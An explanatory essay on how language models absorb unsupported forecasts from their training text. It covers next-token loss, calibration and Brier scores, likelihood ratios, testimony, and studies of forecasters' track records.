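# How a language model should weigh unsupported predictions in its training text

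## Bare predictions, calibration and how language models learn from text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for other people. Much of that text is about the future. Columnists predict election results, analysts forecast share prices, and forum users say what AI will do by the end of the decade, often without giving an argument. A *bare prediction* is a claim that something will happen, made without reasons, evidence or a track record.

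People now ask language models for forecasts, and the models have become good at them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute last collected the human predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from there. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So it matters what models learn from the unsupported forecasts in their training text.

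### One forecast in two forms

The sentence "An AI will win gold at the maths Olympiad" is a bare prediction. It refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students work on six very hard problems. The prediction can never turn out wrong, because it sets no deadline and there is another Olympiad every year.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a forecast with his reasons. He put 8% on an AI winning gold at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits and with a system built beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano had looked up old problems and medal thresholds, and he gave reasons on both sides. The hardest problems looked out of reach for machines, and he gave an AI only a 4%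 chance of solving the hardest one. But solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, some problems yield to mechanical methods, and any of the four contests might have an easy paper.

Readers can use the date to know when to check the forecast, and the probability to measure how wrong it was and compare it with a rival's. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would count in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of two. Readers can also use the reasons to correct the forecast. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition replied that Christiano's two probabilities were too close together, because problem-setters don't much care whether a computer could solve a problem by brute force. Christiano found this plausible.

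Another commenter put the chance at 30%. When asked why, the commenter said it was "just an intuition" that the task would prove easier than most people expected. The forecast had a number, and the thread supplied the date, but the forecast contained nothing that a jury member could correct.

In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had done it, and Christiano later confirmed that the answer was yes. The intuition had come closest of the three, but a reader in 2022 would have had little basis for choosing between it and any other number a stranger might have posted.

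### What next-token training rewards

A language model reads text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact comes next in the document, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that this token would have been a little more probable. For a document x made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training drives down, the *loss*, is

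L(x) = − [ log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

In *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) write the same sum without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "An AI will win gold by 2025", and the model, having read everything up to "by", gives "2025" a probability of 10%. That token adds −ln 0.10, or about 2.30, to the loss. If further training raises the probability to 20%, the token adds about 1.61. The page was published before the outcome existed, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the page's words. The improvement is therefore the same whether or not an AI wins gold at the Olympiad by 2025.

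Christiano's factor of two comes from the same arithmetic. On a base-2 logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave 16% to an event that happened does exactly one bit better than one who gave 8%. A language model in training is therefore also a forecaster under a strict scoring rule, but it forecasts the next piece of text.

As a result, when documents in the corpus give different answers to the same question, training raises the probability of all of them, as Ye and colleagues point out. A web crawl from 2020 will name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and one from 2022 will name Rishi Sunak, and training on both makes both names more likely. Ye and colleagues think it infeasible for a model to sort claims by source and date as it learns them under the present method. In their view, the method does not differentiate between contents and typically takes no account of where or when a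 text arose.

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Where those include a newspaper's name or a date, the model can lower its loss by using them, since a tabloid and a central bank continue their sentences differently. Training therefore favours learning who writes what much more strongly than learning who is right, because knowing who is right lowers the loss only where a later document reports how things turned out.

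### Where a model meets a prediction

A forecast can appear in the text used for *pretraining* or *fine-tuning*. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of texts. In both stages, the forecast changes the model's weights. Its influence then remains in every later conversation, mixed with the influence of the rest of the training text, and usually nothing shows which document it came from.

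A forecast can also appear in the prompt, where a user has pasted it or a search tool has fetched it. It does not change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the text is removed. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, first alone and then with up to ten news snippets per question. In one case, unsupported forecasts in the news changed a model's answer. The question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and policy friction, and was right. After it read headlines from late April and May describing such a rise as "likely", it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65. Karkar and Chopra chose this case to illustrate a failure they call rumour overweighting, and they do not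 count how often it occurred.

Finally, trainers can have the model write forecasts itself and reward it according to how good they are. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (2024) used an early, related method. It applied reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely, to reward Llama 2 7B for passages from which a reader could make well-calibrated forecasts on related questions. Those questions came from an ordinary question-answering dataset, so the answers already existed. If trainers instead use *resolved questions*, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, the reward depends on what happened in the world, a check that next-token training lacks.

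Readers of the research can easily confuse these settings. The tariff example shows how headlines affected an answer when they were in the model's context. We can learn little from it about what effect the same headlines would have had as a few thousand tokens among the trillions in a pretraining corpus.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many different events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecaster to explain two versions of this requirement. The minimal version requires the average forecast probability of rain to equal the share of days on which it rains. A much stricter version, from the statistician Philip Dawid, requires rain on 10% of the days given a 10% chance, on 20% of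 the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

The *Brier score* measures the quality of a set of forecasts in a single number. If fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then over N forecasts

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Here are five invented forecasts, scored first with their probabilities and then as flat statements that the event will or will not happen.

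| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap as a flat statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank holds its rate | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bill passes by June | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ceasefire lasts a month | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Film wins best picture | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Airline goes bankrupt this year | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.128** | **0.200** |

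The forecaster favors the same outcomes in both columns, and four of the five flat statements are right. The flat statements score worse because the one miss carries a full-point penalty. The forecaster had some doubt about the ceasefire, which the flat wording left out.

Two of the five events happened, so a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this set and would score 0.24. The Brier score rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not. Neither measure is very informative over five events, let alone one. For the Olympiad, Christiano's 8% scores about 0.85, Yudkowsky's 16% about 0.71 and the commenter's intuitive 30% scores 0.49, but somebody who says 90% to everything would have beaten all three on that question.

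Scores can also depend on how the prompt asks for a forecast. On Karkar and Chopra's geopolitics questions, without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.40, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 84% of the time and scored 0.12. GPT-4.1 may have been that badly calibrated, but it seems likely that some of the gap comes from the prompt, which asked for a yes or no and a "confidence", while the formula needs the probability of yes. A model that answered "no, 0.9", meaning that it was 90% sure of the no, would get a terrible score for a good forecast if the 0.9 were read as the probability of yes.

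Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining by itself produces calibrated models. They consider taking all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying their probabilities by a factor s, and rescaling everything to sum to 1. If the model were systematically overconfident or underconfident about those outputs, some s slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss. Training would tend to find that improvement, so little of this miscalibration should remain by the end. They cite published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

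But this argument guarantees only that the model matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove their main results for a corpus that contains only valid statements, and they add that real corpora contain many errors, which models may reproduce. On exam questions, the text mostly agrees with the truth, so a model that fits the text will also look calibrated about the truth. Text written about an event before it happens may not agree with the outcome, so a model that fits that text may be poorly calibrated about the event.

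### What people predict and what will happen

A model trained on a page containing a forecast may learn that people predict X, and may also learn that X will happen. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) draws the more general distinction between how often text states something and how often it happens. These frequencies match only if the text consists entirely of faithful reports by people who saw what happened, which is not true of ordinary writing. Models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. And if a tenth of a population says that the Earth is flat, a model that copies the spread of opinion will produce that claim in about a tenth of its answers, possibly with complete confidence.

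Predictions differ from reports because their authors have not seen the outcome. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Observers who report each toss will write "heads" in 60% of their sentences. People who know the bias and guess before the toss each do best by guessing heads, so they will write "heads" in 100% of theirs. Their text overstates the chance of heads by 40 percentage points, even though they are all honest and fully informed. Similarly, a hundred experts who each privately think an event is 60% likely can produce a hundred bare predictions that it will happen.

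The share of people who hold a view can also understate the probability that it is true. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 60 of them will choose the correct answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. How often a prediction appears in text is therefore a poor estimate of its probability, and without knowing how the writers arrived at the prediction, a model cannot tell whether to adjust that estimate up or down.

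Wagner and Abend warn, for the same reason, against reading a model's token probabilities as its estimates of how likely things are in the world. They argue that, of the usual ways of getting a probability from a model, only asking it to state one is meant to produce such an estimate, though models may do it badly.

Models do not always keep claims and beliefs apart, even when the question is explicit. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) asked models whether a user *believed* some claim, varying the wording across 18 verbs. Models could check whether the claim was true and let that override the user's stated belief. The opposite error, treating a belief as a fact, matters most for forecasts.

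A language model should learn accurately how many people in 2022 expected an AI to win Olympiad gold by 2025, but that is a fact about those people, separate from whether an AI would win. If the model ignored their predictions when estimating the chance of a win, it would lose whatever the forecasters knew, and if it adopted the predictions as its own estimate, it would take on the confidence of whoever posts most. How much should learning that people predict X change a model's probability that X will happen?

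## What a prediction without reasons is worth as evidence

It depends on two frequencies: how often people of that sort predict X when X is coming, and how often they predict it when it isn't. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Readers can use it to revise a probability with Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

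The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the prediction, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds afterwards. A reader who knows nothing about the particular case can take the prior odds from the *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind happen.

Suppose 10% of rumoured company takeovers go through. A commentator predicts success for 60% of the takeovers that go through and 30% of those that collapse. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.30 = 2. The prior odds of a takeover are 1 to 9, so if the commentator predicts success, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

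A simple count gives the same result. Among 1,000 rumoured takeovers, 100 go through and the commentator predicts 60 of them. The other 900 collapse, and the commentator wrongly predicts 270 of those. Only 60 of the 330 predictions are right, but the commentator is still worth reading because each prediction nearly doubles the probability of a takeover, from 10% to about 18%. When the commentator doesn't predict a takeover, the probability falls to about 6% (40 of the remaining 670). Readers seldom notice this drop, because commentators don't publish columns to say they have no prediction.

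The commentator's apparent confidence matters only if it is greater when the commentator is right. A motive to make the prediction regardless, such as owning shares in the target company, brings the frequencies of making it when it is true and when it is false closer together. This moves their ratio towards 1, at which the reader learns nothing from the prediction.

### Ten columnists and one opinion

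Now suppose that ten columnists predict the same takeover. Their columns might read the same whether or not they reached the prediction independently, but the probability depends on which is true. If nine of them simply repeat what the first one wrote, those nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 18%. A reader who treats all ten as independent judgements will double the odds ten times, reach 1,024 to 9, and be more than 99% sure. If the ten columnists drew on three independent sources, the odds would be 8 to 9, or about 47%.

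Each of these commentators misses 40% of the takeovers that go through, so if they worked independently, all ten would predict the same takeover only about once in 1,600 rumours. A reader who sees all ten do so every few weeks can be fairly sure that they are reading each other's columns.

Forecasters can agree without copying each other, though. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) reports that most big banks went into 2023 forecasting a recession, which never came. Banks employ their own economists, but those economists have similar training and study much the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. The 101 independent judges in the previous section, whose majority was right 98% of the time, would lose most of their advantage over a single judge if they had all read the same newspaper.

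Repetition adds evidence when the person repeating the claim checks it first. If an editor with separate contacts prints 80% of the commentator's correct predictions and 50% of the mistaken ones, the decision to print has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the probability that a prediction is correct from 18% to about 26%. A website that reprints everything has a ratio of 1, so its reprinting leaves the probability unchanged.

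Journalists face this problem on deadline. *Oil Prices and Lessons for the Press from a Failure of Expertise* takes an example from the war that began when America and Israel attacked Iran. A Qatari minister warned of consequences that could "bring down the economies of the world". Qatar had tried to mediate before the war and feared attacks on its own infrastructure, so reporters had grounds to discount the warning. The paper also advises reporters not to find the prediction more credible once other people repeat it. Repetition is easy to mistake for confirmation because the people repeating a prediction usually leave out the name of the interested party who made it.

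### When the reasons are on the table

Reasons change how much a prediction is worth as evidence because a reader can examine them without relying on the person who gave them. In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist, Barry, and a teenage delinquent, Charles, who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener might give Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. If both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage. But if David argues well and Ernie argues badly, David stays far ahead even after the listener learns that they have the same credentials.

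Yudkowsky explains the difference by tracing what causes what. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that arguments exist, and only through them a sign that the claim is true. A listener who already has the arguments learns nothing more from the belief:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

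Statisticians call this *screening off*. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they then see the sprinkler running, they should raise that to 90%, and the time of day no longer matters.

A prediction without reasons is like Barry's flat assertion, in that the reader has to infer that a person like this probably had grounds for it. That inference depends entirely on who the person is, which the reader of a web forum often doesn't know.

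The equation assumes that the listener can follow the argument and has heard all of it. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence missing from the argument, and that judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely give a full technical case to an audience that can understand it, and that the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still defer too much to authority where they can partly judge the arguments themselves. Another commenter countered 17 years later that popular cranks tend to explain themselves better than experts do, and that their audiences overrate their own ability to spot the flaw.

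Hanson's objection is especially strong for forecasts. A diplomat who has watched a dozen ceasefires collapse may have a justified feeling about the thirteenth but be unable to explain it. Any reasons the diplomat writes down may be a story put together afterwards. A reader can tell whether the feeling is skill or bluff only by checking how the diplomat's earlier forecasts turned out.

### Trusting a stranger's forecast

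Often the reader has only somebody's word for a prediction, with no reasons or track record to judge it by. Philosophers call an assertion by a person or document *testimony* when somebody takes it as evidence for what it asserts. They disagree about whether a hearer needs grounds for trusting testimony.

David Hume argued in his essay on miracles (1748) that we trust testimony because we have found that reports usually match the facts, and that we should trust each kind of report to the extent that it has matched them. Elizabeth Fricker defends a related view in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She argues that hearers must watch a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence rather than simply presume that the speaker is trustworthy, though they needn't collect statistics.

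Thomas Reid, a critic of Hume, wrote in 1764 that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others, without which a child could hardly learn anything. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), found Hume's position circular because most of what anyone knows about how well reports match the facts comes from other people's reports. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that we are entitled to accept an intelligible claim presented as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to.

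These philosophers were mostly thinking about reports, such as a passer-by's directions to the station. The two camps are closer together on forecasts. Reid's tendency to tell the truth is a tendency to say what one believes, and a columnist who sincerely believes that oil will reach $200 can still be wrong. Burge's entitlement lapses when there are stronger reasons against the claim, and a poor record for forecasts of that kind would be such a reason. Fricker's hearer can assume that an ordinary adult knows what he had for breakfast, but not that he knows next year's oil price.

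They would still disagree about an unknown forecaster in a field where nobody has kept score. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a defender of default trust would start above 1 and come down if something looked wrong, while Fricker would probably want some sign of competence before leaving 1 at all. Where outcomes are known, Hume's way of settling the matter seems the best one, because people can count. (Coady might add that they will look up the outcomes in a newspaper.)

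### What the counts show

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known count. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. If two experts make incompatible predictions, at least one is wrong, however good their reputations.

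Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, summarises his findings. Simple mathematical extrapolation typically did better than the experts. More educated and more popular experts were more confident but no more accurate. Experts predicted change too often and the status quo too rarely, and extremists did worse than moderates. The finding about popularity is a problem for anyone reading predictions given without reasons, because the most popular forecasters are the ones whose forecasts people repeat.

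*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses the same data, describes the book's findings as complex and says that reviewers eager to expose pseudo-expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. It says the comparison of the experts to chimpanzees throwing darts, common in popular accounts of the book, goes too far.

Tetlock asked experts his own questions. Donaldson and colleagues, students at Hamilton College, instead graded predictions that people had volunteered, which are more like the predictions that fill the web. They sampled the columns and Sunday talk-show appearances of 26 newspaper columnists, politicians and television guests from September 2007 to December 2008, and found 472 predictions. They used a dictionary of predictive phrases to help rate each one from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will certainly happen). Six of the 26 people did significantly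 better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 could not be distinguished from chance.

This result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds, because they made an average of only about 18 predictions each. Someone who makes 18 predictions has to get 14 right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Several of the 16 may have been decent forecasters whose samples were too small to show it.

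AI has made this sort of counting easier, and the samples are now much larger. *The Ledger*, on the website HN Predictions, has extracted 14,035 forecasts from Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, and graded 5,807 of them against public sources. Of those with a clear verdict, 41% came true, about 12% came partly true and 47% did not. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a hit rate for predictions in ordinary web text, although some of the forum's users will have given reasons for their predictions.

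Even that figure is too high. The site lists 172 graded forecasts with target dates in 2029 or later, and 165 of them came true. That rate is so high because a forecast for 2029 can come true early, but in most cases nobody can mark it wrong until 2029 is over. Without the forecasts for 2026 or later, the hit rate drops to 39%.

Machine grading has other weaknesses. Most hosts of *All-In*, a technology and business podcast, did little better than a coin flip, but the two language models that graded their predictions agreed on only 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to find himself the top-ranked individual in an AI-graded database of tens of thousands of predictions. He advised readers to treat the numbers with caution, since some of what the AI had marked as predictions seemed to be about events already under way. The database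 ranks people by the Wilson score, which in its usual form is the low end of the range of accuracies consistent with a person's record. Nine right out of ten gives about 0.60, and 80 out of 100 gives about 0.71, so the longer record ranks higher.

Human graders disagree too. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often credit him with 86% accuracy, but a stricter count of the same predictions came to 7%.

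### From a hit rate to a likelihood ratio

The commentator on takeovers was right 18% of the time and had a likelihood ratio of 2. So a hit rate alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is useful. The likelihood ratio is the odds of a hit divided by the odds of the base rate. Here are the likelihood ratios that a 41% hit rate, like that of the Hacker News forecasters, would imply for events with different base rates.

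| Base rate of the events predicted | Likelihood ratio if 41% of predictions come true |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 41% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.46 |

Given the forum's record, its users' predictions are strong evidence if they mostly predict things that happen one time in ten, but if they mostly predict things that happen more often than not, the same record means that readers should lower their estimates. Comparing the record with a coin flip makes sense only for events with a base rate near 50%, and few of the published counts give the base rate.

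In a study of Wall Street, for example, Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade by 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund. A second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that moved markets. Mouynes treats this as failure, and she may be right, since an outlook that lists ten risks has ten chances to name the event. But so many events could move markets in a given year that 16% might be rather good. Mouynes also runs her own advisory firm, so she may have an interest in making the banks look bad. Her stronger criticism is that the outlooks give no odds or deadlines.

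In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky takes a kinder view of low hit rates. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they had thought about the future but weren't famous for having been right about it. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. These were casual predictions with no probabilities and little or no reasoning, so they are close to bare predictions in the strict sense.

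Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right in 10 cases out of 21, Clarke in 14 out of 24 and Heinlein in 1 out of 17. If we guess that 10% of such predictions come true, Asimov's likelihood ratio is about 8 and Heinlein's is about 0.6. The three writers' predictions would then deserve very different weight, even though they made the same kind of claim in the same kind of magazine during the same period, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording whose were more reliable.

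Karnofsky repeatedly finds hit rates of 40–50% in studies of interesting long-range predictions, often from people who had sounded much more certain. He accepts the criticism that forecasters were overconfident, but not the one often conflated with it, that they had nothing to offer. He had a stake in the answer, since he was defending forecasts about AI at the time, but the distinction is right because a reader can correct for overconfidence by relying on the forecaster's record instead of their tone.

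Feedbagel's *The Economist uses AI to audit the accuracy of its own predictions* reports that *The Economist* has used AI to check the predictions in its leaders (unsigned editorials). In *Prediction*, the novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes the magazine's editors as writing that their record is good when they are moderately out of consensus, and that their more outlandish predictions are more often wrong. Grunberg is unconvinced and tells readers to cherish the black swans. He may have a point, because the same pattern would appear even if the editors were equally skilled at both kinds of prediction. If each prediction doubles the odds of the event (a likelihood ratio of 2), predictions of events with a 40% base rate come true 57% of the time, and those with a 10% base rate come true 18% of the time.

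All of this requires a complete list of a person's predictions. Mouynes describes Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online when people circulated clips of him predicting the war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. He had made hundreds of predictions, most of which had either failed or were still open. A correct prediction by somebody the reader had picked out beforehand is weak evidence, so Mouynes goes a little too far when she writes, "A hit is not evidence". But readers came across Jiang's prediction because it had come true, and they would have come across somebody's correct prediction of the war even if nobody had been able to foresee it.

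### Whether reasons go with accuracy

The evidence supports a narrower claim than that people who give reasons are generally better forecasters. It therefore doesn't justify discounting every prediction made without reasons and keeping the rest.

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2021) used computational text analysis to study the explanations people wrote in forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters were more likely than others to set conflicting considerations against each other and to use comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things had happened before. Training and teamwork, which made forecasters more accurate, also made their explanations more like those of the best forecasters.

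So some features of a written argument are associated with accuracy. But everyone in that comparison had written an explanation, so although it can help readers choose among explanations, it doesn't show whether a forecast with a mediocre explanation is better than one with none.

Tetlock's study of experts suggests that a prediction might not be more reliable just because it comes with an argument. He divided the experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own, and hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Donaldson and colleagues report that the foxes were more accurate in virtually all fields and over all time periods. Hedgehogs deduce their forecasts from their big idea with great confidence, and the result is probably often a better essay than a fox's list of considerations on both sides. A reader who gives forecasts credit for having an argument will therefore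 give hedgehogs credit for theirs.

Arguments about the future also persuade by telling a story, but each step in the story can go wrong. Suppose a forecaster explains that a drought will raise food prices, that the higher prices will cause riots, and that the riots will bring down the government. If each step has a 70% chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a 34% chance. A columnist who predicts only that the government will fall makes a much less convincing claim, but one that is at least as likely to be true, because the government could also fall for other reasons.

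The main benefit of giving reasons may be that they help other people evaluate a forecast. Readers can check a stated reason, as the competition juror did with Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. They can also see when two forecasts rest on the same opinion poll and avoid counting it twice. Reasons can help in both ways even if the person who gave them isn't good at forecasting.

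### When a number beats an essay

A forecast given without reasons may still be backed by its source's track record. Such a forecast is not strictly a bare prediction, though it may look like one on the page, and it can deserve far more weight than a good argument.

Prediction market prices are the usual example of predictions without reasons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Across the sample, events given a particular probability happened at about that rate, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

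If such a platform puts a takeover at 70%, a reader with no other information should adopt the 70%. Averaging it with the 10% base rate would be a mistake, because the traders already know that rate. Moving from 10% to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of 21, about ten times that of the commentator who writes columns. The number comes without an explanation, but the reader doesn't need one unless they know something the traders don't.

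In a contrasting case, *The Economist* argued at the end of April 2026 that oil traders were in "la-la land" for thinking that the price would fall to $88 by the end of the year. When Brent crude cost just over $70, the editors admitted their error, in a passage that Grunberg quotes in *Prediction*. The traders' figure was also too high, but it was much closer than the editorial. This is one case, and it is famous because the editors admitted they were wrong, so it deserves the same caution as the example of Jiang's war.

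Individuals can build up a record like a market's if they use numbers. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, made 50 predictions about 2025 and gave each an 80% chance. Depending on who is judging, 34 or 35 came true (68% or 70%). A reader can therefore treat an 80% from Yglesias as roughly 70%, even if he gives no reasons for it. The reader would be wise to go lower on foreign elections, where only four of his ten predictions came true.

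The forecaster behind a prediction may now be a machine. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the specialised systems built by forecasting start-ups already match the best humans, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. Until recently, anyone who wanted forecasts of that quality had to hire a team of superforecasters, which took weeks and cost thousands of dollars, or hope that a prediction market covered their question. Alexander's list of open research questions begins with whether the machines do as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

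A good record in one field may not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies, whom many readers discount because they have products to sell, were only a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

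That last rule is another way to use a source with an obvious motive. The heads of AI companies would probably have promised fast progress anyway, which should push the likelihood ratio of their predictions towards 1. But they also knew what their laboratories were working on, and they changed their predicted dates as they learned more. A reader who knew the direction and rough size of their exaggeration could correct for it, but wouldn't know either for an anonymous forum user.

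### Predictions that deserve no weight at all

A prediction provides no evidence only if its author is equally likely to make it whether or not the event is coming. A newsletter that predicts a stock market crash every January makes the same prediction before crashes and before calm years, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A prediction with no deadline, like the one about Olympiad gold, provides almost no evidence.

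Most forecasters are less consistent than that, and even a bad forecaster's predictions are informative. If Heinlein's likelihood ratio on difficult predictions really was about 0.6, hearing him predict an unlikely event should have lowered a reader's probability for it from 10% to about 6%.

For a dated prediction by a stranger with no known motive or record, a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable. That range is a judgement, because most counts of past predictions lack the base rates needed to estimate it more precisely. With a ratio this low, the probability of the event still depends mostly on its base rate. A ratio of 2 raises the probability of an event that happens 10% of the time to 18%, and of one that happens 60% of the time to 75%. A reader who believed the stranger outright would therefore be far too confident about the first event, and much less so about the second.

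## How training turns repeated claims into beliefs

Next-token training makes the words of each prediction slightly more probable, but it never computes a likelihood ratio. A model's beliefs about the future are the cumulative result of these updates over trillions of tokens.

"Belief" is shorthand here. Researchers in this field say that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim however the question is worded, uses it in related tasks and keeps asserting it when challenged.

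### From one sentence to a probability

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The bill will pass in June", and the model has read as far as "in". The model computes a raw score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. If "June" gets probability p, training pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p, and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. The push on "June" is 0.9 when p is 10% and only 0.1 when p is 90%, so it weakens as repetition raises p, and a claim's early appearances change the model most.

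The model computes the scores from its weights instead of storing them. It uses the same weights for every other sentence, so a change that makes "June" more likely here can also change how it answers "When will the bill become law?" How far the change spreads depends a lot on what other text the model is trained on.

A reason placed before a claim can weaken training's push toward that claim. If the text first says that the government has promised a vote just before the summer recess, the model can partly infer "June" from the promise. Its p is then higher, so training strengthens the link between the bill and the month less. A bare prediction gives no such help, so the model can lower its loss only by remembering the claim or by learning what sort of writer makes it. If so, next-token training teaches unsupported claims more strongly than supported ones, whereas a careful reader would give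 supported claims more weight. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it by training one model on bare forecasts and another on reasoned ones.

Documents often disagree. Suppose a share q of them say "June", the rest say "July", and nothing else in the text tells the two groups apart. The June documents push the score of "June" up by 1 − p, and the July documents push it down by p, so the average push is

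q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

Training stops pushing the model's probability for a prediction up or down only when that probability equals the share of documents that make the prediction. If 70 of 100 documents predict that a bill will pass in June, a model with enough training will assign June a probability of 70%, regardless of when or whether the bill passes. If all 100 predict June, the probability will settle near 100%, even if the writers were unsure.

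Copying the frequencies in the training text is the natural baseline, but a real model departs from it because its capacity is limited and because some claims fit better with the rest of what it has learned.

### How often a model has to see a claim

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is public, through pretraining. They tested it on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. To estimate how often each fact appeared in the training text, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. By the end of training, the logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

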